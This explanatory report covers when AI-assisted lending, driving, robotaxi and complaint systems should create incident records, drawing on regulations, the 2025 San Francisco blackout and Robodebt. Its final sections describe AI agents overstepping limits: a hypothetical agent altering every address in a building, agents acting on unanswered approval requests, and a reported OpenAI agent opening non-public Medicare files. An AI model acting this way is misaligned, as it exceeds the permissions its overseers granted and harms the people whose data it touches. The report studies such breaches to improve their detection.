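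The direction of an override determines whom a mistake harms and whether anyone will discover it. If the officer wrongly approves a loan, the lender loses money and can see the default in its accounts. If she wrongly refuses one, the applicant goes without the loan, and there will be no repayment history to show the mistake. The manual describes a technique called reject inferencing, in which a bank makes assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed. Those assumptions may help in building a model, but they can't show whether a particular refusal was right. A high-side override therefore needs better evidence at the time of the decision.

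In manual chapters dated March 2007, the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score. It tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that management reads the override reports, and check that the bank tracks how the loans perform. It accepts that overrides may rise temporarily while staff learn to trust a new system.

The newest US guidance is less specific. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 model-risk guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and notes that documentation can help a bank track exceptions, which could include overrides. The guidance is not binding, is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative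 and agentic AI. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). US lenders therefore have a good deal of freedom to decide which overrides to record.

Some other regulators are more demanding. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to document, justify and approve overrides of a model's inputs as well as its outputs. The teams that develop and validate the model must then assess whether a weakness in it caused the overrides. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify overrides of credit ratings and track their performance separately. A bank couldn't comply with either rule by keeping only the final decisions, although neither, as worded, requires a separate investigable record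 for each override.

### Serious errors without an override

An override trigger works only if somebody disagrees with the machine's decision. The model refused the decorator automatically and no officer saw her case, so there was no override to record.

A human reviewer may not help if she defers to the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues define automation bias as following a tool's recommendation even when available information would show it to be wrong. When a loan officer with this bias confirms a mistaken refusal, the log looks the same as if the refusal had been correct. Because officers who defer rarely override the model, a trigger based on overrides could create the fewest records at the lenders where this bias is worst.

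Officers are likely to defer to the system to some extent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting a system's output quickly. But some people ignore good advice, especially after they have seen a tool fail. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The lender therefore has to find out whether its own officers defer too much or too little.

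A lender could start by treating an unusually low override rate as a trigger for a record. If most officers reject the model's recommendation in about 12% of borderline cases and one officer does so in 1%, the lender could open a single file on her reviews and re-examine a sample of the decisions in which she agreed with the model. She may have had easier cases, so the comparison is fair only if the lender distributes applications evenly. The comparison also fails if the whole team defers to the model, because then nobody's rate is unusual.

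Very short review times are a more precise trigger because each one belongs to a particular decision. An officer who confirms a refusal four seconds after opening a twenty-page file has not read it. The refusal may still be correct, but the lender can no longer claim that a person reviewed it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that an officer did read the file, because she may have left it open while doing something else, and more officers will do this once they know someone is timing them.

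Both triggers are worth having, but they are reasonable guesses rather than established practice. Gaube and colleagues still list choosing monitoring signals among the field's challenges. A more direct check would be to give officers fictional applications with known errors and count how many they catch. Allegheny's software fault was an accidental version of this test. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately running such a test on real child-welfare cases would be unethical. Fictional loan applications avoid that problem because they put no real applicant at risk.

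The lender's trigger should also not encourage officers to defer to the model. If an officer has to fill in a long form whenever she disagrees with the model but no form when she agrees, she has a reason to agree. Choosing a code should take her a few seconds, and someone else should assemble the full record when the lender needs one. Asking her for a reason in a small random sample of the cases where she agrees would make the burden more even.

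### Which overrides need a full record

The lender should give every override a reason code. It should also open a full record when the override may point to a fault that affects other people, or when nobody will be able to check the decision later.

| Override | What to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reports that an input or the model's output is factually wrong | A full record, or an addition to the existing file on the same fault | The fault may also affect applicants whose cases no officer sees |
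| The officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, and no document supports the reason | A full record | No later repayment can show whether the refusal was right |
| The officer gives no usable reason, even when asked again | A full record | Nobody can tell what the override means |
| Later evidence contradicts the officer's reason | A full record | The officer may have made a mistake or hidden the real reason |
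| The officer relies on a document that the model does not use | A reason code and a link to the document | Repayments, grouped by code, will show whether such judgements are sound |
| The lender's policy has changed | A reason code and the date of the change | One file on the outdated model covers every such override |
| The officer postpones the decision | A reason code | There is no final decision to investigate yet |

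Under these rules, the misread bank statement would get a full record, and the nurse and the taxi driver would each get a code. The misread bonus would also get a full record, because the officer would report it as a model error. Whoever opened the file would then find that the officer had made the error.

The lender should also compare the coded overrides as a group. It should open a file on the pattern if one code suddenly becomes common after a software update, or if officers override the model to refuse women more often than to refuse men. Every month, someone should check a few coded overrides in full, because a wrong code can hide a bad decision. Choosing overrides from the officers who override most, as the Harvard study did with prescribers, is a good way to find mistakes. To estimate how often all officers make mistakes, the lender would need a random sample of overrides.

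## When should a failed handoff create a record?

A loan officer can override the model only in cases that reach her. Suppose the hypothetical lender's software sends a plasterer's borderline application to an officer who left the company in March. Nobody approves or refuses it. The only log entry shows that the software sent the case at 10:14.

A failed handoff is harder to detect than an override because the software has to detect that a step has not happened. It can do that only if it stores the time of each step and has a time limit for the next one.

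### Where a handoff can fail

A complete handoff has six steps. The system detects that it should not continue alone and sends a request for help. A person then receives the request, understands it, takes control of the task and acts.

| Step | What can go wrong | Times to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects its limit | It carries on when it should have stopped | None at the time, because no handoff begins |
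| It asks for help | The request never leaves, or goes to the wrong place | Detection and sending |
| A person receives the request | It waits in a queue or an abandoned inbox | Sending and first opening |
| She understands it | Information is missing, or she misreads it | Opening and decision, though this is weak evidence |
| She takes control | She assumes that a colleague has the case, or the system keeps acting | Opening and acceptance; acceptance and the system's last action |
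| She acts | She decides too late, or her decision never takes effect | Acceptance, decision and effect |

The decorator's case failed at the first step, because the statement reader did not flag her income as uncertain. A trigger based on handoffs would have missed it, and so would one based on overrides.

As with overrides, the time an officer spends on a case is poor evidence that she understood it. The lender can judge her understanding later only if it keeps the request as it appeared on her screen. If the request read "borderline, please decide" and left out the two conflicting bank statements, the request was at fault.

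### Handoffs from a car to its driver

Automated driving has unusually precise definitions of these steps. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods at up to 130 km/h. They operate on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

When the driver must take over again, the system issues a "transition demand". The reason may be planned, such as a motorway exit, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The car immediately suspends any built-in display the driver was using for something other than driving. If the driver doesn't take over while the demand lasts, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which can include stopping.

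The regulation also provides for a data storage system, whose purpose is to let someone determine how the driver and the automated system interacted. TRL, a British transport research organisation, compares this kind of system to an aircraft's black box and describes it as a log of time-stamped flags. Each of these flags helps to reconstruct a handoff:

- Whether the automated system was in control. This shows who was driving at a given moment, and a change of control after a demand shows that the driver took over.
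- Whether the system issued a takeover request. With its time, this shows whether the driver had a warning and how long she had to respond.
- When an emergency manoeuvre began. Under Regulation 157, the car performs one when a collision is imminent, so the flag suggests that there was no time for an orderly handoff.
- When the car moved to a minimal-risk condition. This may mean that nobody responded.

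The last flag is ambiguous without the others because, under Regulation 157, a car can stop by itself in a minimum-risk manoeuvre after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, as well as after the driver ignores a demand.

Small changes in definition can alter what a car must record. The regulation requires a record when a car abandons a lane change "procedure", and GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to replace "procedure" with "manoeuvre". The procedure begins when the indicators come on, whereas the manoeuvre begins when a front tyre crosses the lane marking. The new wording would therefore exclude cases in which the car signalled but stayed in its lane.

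According to the same report, the UN's working party agreed that the stored data is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, though people may also use it to settle liability. This helps explain why the flags record so little. They can show that a driver took control six seconds after the system demanded it, but not whether she understood what was wrong.

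When a driver takes over promptly at a motorway exit, log entries are enough. An unanswered demand to take over should create an investigable record even if the car stops safely, because the driver may have been asleep or ill, or may never have noticed the warning.

### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take immediate control.

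California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced these reports in new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new reporting measures. Inside Global Tech notes that the exact duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

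The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. A company whose test drivers intervened at the first doubt could look worse than one whose drivers waited until the last moment. The department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, but the rule's definition was narrower. The reports may therefore have included some routine or precautionary takeovers because of how companies applied the rule.

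The new rule also has a weakness, because someone has to decide that the system failed. Suppose a car heads for a closed lane with every sensor working, and the test driver takes over. The company could plausibly call the takeover a precaution and report nothing. Yet a takeover without a fault message may be the best evidence that a system cannot detect its own limits. A company should log every takeover for its own use and open a file whenever a later review suggests that the car was about to do something dangerous.

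### Robotaxis that wait for remote help

A robotaxi has no driver on board, so it sends its request to a remote worker. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, had to decide which of the resulting stops operators should have to report. Its staff proposed a report every time a car defaulted to a low-risk state. Three operators, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve in person. San Francisco suggested that reports of every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if many calls indicated no problem.

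The Commission settled on a compromise in November 2024. A "stoppage event" occurs when a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help and stays stopped for a set time. Stops of two minutes or more require an individual report, while stops of 30 seconds or more count towards monthly totals for the fleet. The longer threshold is meant to catch the more disruptive stops without overwhelming staff with reports of minor ones.

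An individual report gives when and where the car stopped, when it moved again, what it blocked and how the stop ended. If a worker had to go to the car, the report also gives the dispatch and arrival times. But the minimum fields don't include when the car requested remote help or when the request was answered. A regulator could learn that a car stood still for four minutes, but not whether the request sat in a queue or a remote worker answered at once and misread the scene.

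### The San Francisco power cut

That omission mattered on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to congestion.

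Waymo initially withheld the number of stops and the timeline, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the Commission a fuller account. The city replied in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened | Source |
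|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Traffic lights start to fail | Waymo |
| About 2:20 pm | Firefighters reaching the substation behind the power cut find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
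| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest volume of incident reports | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The stops total at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that it isn't always possible to tell whether a car needed help without an expert review. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops, since there were only 829 cars.

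Most of these delays would have looked minor if recorded separately. A car sent a reasonable request, a worker eventually answered it and the car moved on. The harm came from many cars waiting at the same time. Bryant Walker Smith wrote for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

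The emergency hotline failed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, according to the SFMTA. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a hearing in March, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from cars. The hotline, which people needed when a car stopped responding, was therefore overloaded at the same time as the channel it was supposed to back up. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which sets a clear point at which such a call is late.

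Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Such an alert could have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. The alert should also open a single file on the surge, containing requests per minute, waiting times, the number of remote workers on duty, and what managers knew and decided. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had per car, or how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether Waymo had too few workers or its cars sent too many unnecessary requests.

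The city's own records could not supply the missing information. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but the SFMTA believes this is an undercount because staff put emergency work before paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four. An organisation that relies on people to write down failed handoffs will tend to have the worst records of its busiest days, so software should store the times automatically.

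### Chat assistants and AI agents

Customer service can fail at the same steps. Suppose the lender's website has a chat assistant that can transfer customers to an adviser. A customer types "I want to talk to a person" three times, and each time the assistant replies with a link to a help page. The assistant never requests a transfer, so the customer never enters the queue, and the lender's waiting-time figures still look good because they leave her out. To find her, the lender has to search its chats for customers who asked for a person and were never transferred.

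Other customers enter the queue but never reach anyone. If the software closes every waiting chat as "resolved" when the advisers go home at six, those chats appear in the log as successful conversations. The lender could catch this by checking whether an adviser wrote anything before each chat closed.

AI agents add a complication, because an agent may be able to act while its request is waiting. Imagine that the lender uses an agent to correct customers' data, and that an officer must approve any change to a recorded income. The agent asks for approval at nine in the morning and nobody answers. What happens next depends on the default:

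- If the agent waits indefinitely, the customer keeps the wrong income on file.
- If the request expires, the correction may disappear from everyone's list of work.
- If the software treats silence as consent, the agent changes the figure without any human decision.

The lender shouldn't treat silence as consent to an action it considered serious enough to need approval. If its software does, every action taken this way needs its own record. Even an explicit approval may not have covered what the agent then did.

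Adding approval requests does not necessarily make a system safer. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. An officer who can carefully consider ten requests a day from one agent may miss half the requests, or approve them unread, when twenty agents are sending them.

### Refused, late and unanswered requests

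A refused request reaches a person who declines it. A refusal is often a sign that the handoff worked, because the officer considered the agent's proposed correction and found it wrong. A late request gets an answer after the time limit, and an unanswered one gets no answer before it expires or someone closes it. The lender should decide which of these need a record based on what happened to the task and to anyone waiting for it.

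| Request | Open a record for one case | Open a record only for a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The system acted anyway, or everyone declined the task and nobody took it on | Several people refuse for the same reason, such as missing information |
| Late | The delay harmed someone, created a danger or missed a legal deadline | Answers arrive late without consequences, but the number or length of delays rises |
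| Unanswered | Someone is still waiting for a decision, a driver did not respond to a demand to take over, or the system treated silence as consent | The system safely cancelled a task that nobody was waiting for, and this keeps happening |

Under these rules, the car that delayed the ambulance would get its own file, linked to the surge file. A three-minute stop on an empty street would be an entry in the surge file, even if a regulator also required an individual report.

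The plasterer would get a file as soon as his application passed its time limit, because he is still waiting for a decision. Whoever opens it should search for everything else the software has sent to the departed officer since March. If there are thirty more applications in her inbox, they belong in the same file, and the lender needs to decide them all before it investigates why nobody redirected her work.

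## When should a complaint create a record?

Triggers based on overrides or handoffs would not have created a record of the decorator's refusal. The hypothetical lender learned that its software had misread the bank statement only because the decorator telephoned. She spotted the error at once because she knew what she earned. The lender had no other figure to check against its software's.

People who complain may also know what happened after the decision. The lender's system treats a refusal as a finished case and has no field to record that the decorator couldn't buy the van and lost work without it. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when a failure does a little harm to each of many people, reports from those people may be the only way to detect it.

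### Faults that monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents from Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, which give customers access to models such as GPT-4, with an equal number from the company's other cloud services, all between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7%.

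The gap is partly due to immaturity, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. But even a well-tuned monitor would miss some faults. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It doesn't count a wrong answer returned without an error message as a failure, and Chen and colleagues note that users often report such cases. Invalid outputs made up 14.5% of the severe incidents they studied in depth. The decorator's refusal was a similar fault, because every program at the lender ran normally.

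The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as customer complaints. It is also a share of only the incidents that came to light at one company, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed.

Contested decisions differ from cloud incidents in other ways. If a customer's requests keep timing out, the customer and the engineer will usually agree that something is broken. A refused applicant and a lender may disagree about whether anything went wrong, and the applicant stands to gain if the lender changes its mind. Customers also notice an outage quickly, whereas a refused applicant may assume the lender had a good reason.

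Reports from people take more work to route than reports from monitors. In the Microsoft data, 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported had to move to another team, compared with about 9% of those that monitors reported. A monitor's ticket often identifies the service at fault, which a complaint like the decorator's cannot do.

### Most people do not appeal

Complaints reveal faults only if people make them, and people may rarely do so. In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own insurance for older and disabled people, and they require advance approval for some treatments. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests for approval in full or in part. Patients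 or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions under appeal. Nobody appealed the other denials, which numbered about 3.6 million.

Some insurers use AI to review requests, but it did not make all these decisions. The data these insurers submit to the government do not show where they use it.

The reversal rate on appeal also doesn't show that four in five denials were wrong. KFF points out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a persistent doctor. The reversals amount to about 9% of all denials. If the uncontested denials had been appealed and reversed at the same rate, the figure would be about 81%. An organisation can't tell from appeals alone which figure is closer to the truth, so it needs another way to estimate unreported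 faults.

A low appeal rate doesn't show that the decisions were good. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. Perhaps only patients with very strong cases appealed equipment denials. Still, a reviewer who went by appeal rates would have looked at the ambulance denials first.

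The way an organisation handles appeals can affect the results too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% for private plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% does not show a fall from the older 80.7% figure, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

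One possible explanation is that an independent body automatically reviews every denial a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully the first time. The other two markets have no automatic outside review. If nobody checks the complaints the lender rejects, its staff have less reason to look carefully at them, so someone outside the complaints team should re-examine a sample of the rejections.

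The insurers did not have to publish the reasons for their reversals, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The lender should therefore note in each file whether it changed a decision because the applicant supplied something new or because the original decision was mistaken, since only a mistaken decision is evidence of a fault in the system.

### Robodebt and the limits of fixing one case at a time

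Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes how recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and how the Department of Human Services checked those reports against averages calculated from the tax office's annual income data. The check used simple automated arithmetic, not machine learning.

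Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits in the second half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the calculation treats A$13,000 of it as earned in months when she had no work, and she appears to owe money. If she complains and sends her payslips, a clerk can cancel the debt and close the case. That would be the right answer for her, but the same calculation would go on producing false debts for other people with irregular work, and a clerk who saw only her file would have little reason to suspect it.

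APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, reports the public inquiry's finding that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations about warnings from individual cases. It recommended that the welfare agency have a system for identifying tribunal cases that raised significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions that raised such issues, and that managers review and respond to feedback from front-line staff. These recommendations suggest that the inquiry did not think important cases could be relied on to reach the people who could change the scheme, though they do not prove that officials closed complaints without comparing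 them.

Better links between complaints would not have been enough. The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, yet the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia accuses the previous government's ministers of ignoring or dismissing concerns for almost five years. He was judging his political opponents, but the dates make it hard to argue that nobody in government had heard the criticism.

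Whoever investigates a group of complaints at the lender should therefore be able to suspend the part of the system under suspicion. The people affected may also need protection in the meantime. The inquiry recommended that staff should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

### Which complaints to record, and when to investigate them together

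The lender should open a record for every complaint that contests a decision, whether it disputes a fact, the reason for the decision or the way the lender reached it. Complaints about other matters, such as hold music, can stay in the customer service log. The person doesn't have to use the word "complaint" or fill in a form. If an applicant tells a branch clerk "that isn't my income", the lender should open a record. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a month and one in ten contests the decision, this rule creates about 100 records a month.

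Each record should link to the decision and to the version of the model that made it. It should also list the versions of the other programs that handled the applicant's data, because the fault may lie in one of those. Imagine that the lender updates its statement reader and then receives these complaints:

| Version of the statement reader | Applications processed | Complaints that dispute the income figure | Complaints per 10,000 applications |
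|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20,000 | 16 | 8 |
| New | 2,000 | 12 | 60 |

The old version has more complaints, but the new version's complaint rate is more than seven times as high. If the lender had recorded only the credit model's version, which did not change, it would have seen 28 complaints about 22,000 applications and no pattern.

A cluster like this should lead to a joint investigation with its own file, linked to the individual complaints. The complaints might share something other than software, such as coming from self-employed applicants or concerning one sentence in the refusal letter that many people misunderstand. It helps if clerks choose the disputed fact from a short list, as long as they also keep the person's own words, because a new kind of fault may not fit the list.

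Once the lender has found a cause, it should not wait for a cluster of complaints. The compliance officer needed only the decorator's complaint to trace her wrong income to the statement reader. The lender should then open the joint file and search for everyone else whose income the software may have misread, including people who never complained. Clusters are most useful when each complaint is inconclusive alone, for example when forty refusals all look defensible but thirty-five of the applicants are women. The lender must still compare those forty with all its refusals, because women may have been more willing to complain.

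Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or several. The lender can count both ways by keeping individual files under a joint file. Each applicant still gets an answer about the decision in her own case, and the lender needs to collect the shared evidence about the software only once.

### Duplicate, mistaken and organised complaints

If the decorator telephones, sends an email and then writes to an ombudsman, all three messages should go into one file, and the lender should count her once when it looks for clusters. The lender should not discard the later messages as duplicates, because they may contain new evidence and a second complaint often means that the first reply did not deal with the problem.

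Some complainants will be wrong. For example, an applicant may quote her income before tax when the form asked for income after tax. The lender can't know this until someone checks, so it has to open the record first. If many people make the same mistake, the form probably needs rewording. The lender also shouldn't assume that people raise more false alarms than software does. In the generative AI services that Chen and colleagues studied, 6.6% of the incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those reported by monitors. In Microsoft's other services, the rates were 4.8% for people and 3.8% for monitors. A false alarm about an outage differs from an unfounded complaint about a loan, so these figures are only a reason for the lender to check its own.

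Organised complaints are harder to count. Suppose a consumer group publishes a template letter and 300 applicants send it to a lender in one week. The increase shows that the campaign reached people, and the lender should not treat it as an increase in faults. Nor should it dismiss the letters because their wording is identical, since the group may have noticed a pattern that no applicant could see alone. The lender should open a record for each letter that identifies a decision, mark it as part of the campaign, and exclude the marked letters from its usual complaint rates. It can then test the group's claim by re-examining a random sample of the relevant decisions, including some about people who did not write. Letters that object to automated lending in general can share one file.

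### People who do not know that AI was involved

Asking "Does your complaint concern an AI system?" on a complaint form will miss many complaints that should create a record, including the decorator's. The lender should identify the system from the application number so that the record never depends on the applicant naming it.

Records created by complaints don't help people who don't know that anything went wrong. An applicant charged too high an interest rate may never learn that a correct income figure would have lowered it. Someone whose income the software overstated has no reason to object until she can't keep up with the repayments. Complaints about a lending model will therefore tend to reveal wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful approvals.

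*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they have no insight into why an algorithm made them. The EU's AI Act addresses this through a right to an explanation and a right to complain to an authority.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the deployer to explain clearly and meaningfully what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

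The right does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or to the extent that other EU law already provides it. In a commentary on the article, AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be the person whom the decision affected, so the consumer group could complain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 85* says that the authority takes such complaints into account in its market surveillance, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a new decision. Misreading a bank statement does not in itself breach the Act, so the decorator would need grounds to believe that the lender had broken one of the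 Act's rules, for example by failing to keep logs.

She would also have to find the right authority. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that its AI Office alone supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A complaint about the lender's model would go to a national authority. If that authority contacts the lender, the lender should treat the inquiry as a complaint.

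Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change them. But as with the duty to report serious incidents, the delay to the high-risk rules makes it doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 against the lender before December 2027.

A request for an explanation may not be a complaint, but the lender should still preserve the evidence when it receives one. It needs the data that the model used to explain the decision accurately, and the applicant may later object. A detailed reply can help applicants spot faults and report them. The decorator complained because the refusal letter contained her supposed income. If it had mentioned only "affordability", she would have had no figure to correct. Article 86 does not specify whether the "main elements" of a decision include the actual figures, but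 including them would help the lender learn of errors.

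## When should a policy breach create a record?

The decorator complained because she could see that her income was wrong, but many policy breaches give nobody a reason to complain. If the hypothetical lender's model kept using postcodes after the credit committee had forbidden them, each applicant would still receive an ordinary letter with a plausible reason. Somebody would discover the breach only by comparing what the model did with what the committee allowed. Who broke the rule determines who can make that comparison and who would rather avoid it.

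### Users, systems and operators

Users breach policy when they ask a system for something its usage policy forbids, such as when a customer asks the lender's chat assistant for her ex-husband's loan balance. The lender can detect this automatically because the request passes through its own software. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of detection that large AI developers use. Filters screen requests and answers in real time, slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the real-time checks missed. The customer has an interest in leaving no record, and the company may too, because a record can later prove that the company knew about the breach.

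A system breaks the rules when it exceeds its permissions or its instructions. The lender's data-correction agent needs an officer's approval to change a recorded income, so software can detect a change made without approval. Breaches of instructions are harder to detect. If an officer asks the agent to correct one customer's address and it changes the addresses of everyone in the building, its permissions may cover every change, and only someone who knows the original request can tell that the agent went too far. The team that runs the agent and the company that supplied it both have a reason to dismiss the episode as a glitch.

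Operators break the rules when they use a system outside its approved purpose. The lender approved its model for loan decisions, but a manager starts running job applicants through it because he thinks people who repay loans make reliable staff. The model returns valid scores and no alarm goes off. The rejected candidates don't know the model exists. A colleague could report the manager, or an auditor could notice scores that don't match any loan application. This kind of breach is the hardest to record because the organisation at fault also keeps the records.

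A standard reporting procedure may not solve that problem. ServiceNow's *AI cases* (2026), documentation for a commercial product, describes a case record for suspected policy violations and other incidents. An "AI steward" or the system's owner reports the case, and an analyst determines whether a breach occurred. Opening the record on suspicion makes sense, as it does for complaints. But if the system's owner is the manager who is scoring job applicants, he is unlikely to report himself. Other employees need a way to report him without his knowledge, and someone outside his department should hold the file.

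Companies can also gain by blaming a breach on the user. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken federal privacy law by enabling people to generate sexualised deepfakes with the Grok chatbot. According to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?*, the companies argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. The commissioner disagreed and held the companies accountable for how their system handled personal information. The same event can be a breach by both the user and the operator, so whoever opens a file should treat the initial classification of the breach as provisional.

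### Blocked attempts and completed breaches

A breach is complete when the forbidden thing happens, for example when the assistant reveals the ex-husband's balance. If a filter or a missing permission prevents it, the breach is only a blocked attempt.

The AI Incident Database usually leaves out events that a built-in safeguard stopped. The lender shouldn't copy that rule, because a blocked attempt can still be informative, depending on who made it. The agent's first blocked attempt to change an income without approval should create a record, because the same software handles every customer's data. A customer's first blocked request for someone else's balance can stay in the log, since it tells the lender about only that customer.

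A company should still be able to count a customer's attempts to breach its policy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT blocks requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that under new rules the user also sees a warning and loses access to the account for 24 hours. OpenAI permanently bans accounts that repeatedly break its CSAM rules. A company can apply a rule like this only if it links each blocked attempt to an account.

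A log entry marked "blocked" also covers only one attempt. Before closing a file, the reviewer should check whether the same user or agent later managed to do what was blocked.

### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this about two months later, in August, and reported it to the Australian government in September.

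The first delay raises the question of why OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal the breach sooner, and the second raises the question of what the company was doing once it knew. It might have been establishing which files the agent had opened, or deciding whether to tell anyone. A file with a single "incident date" would not show these delays separately. The date the company became aware also matters because some legal reporting deadlines run from that day.

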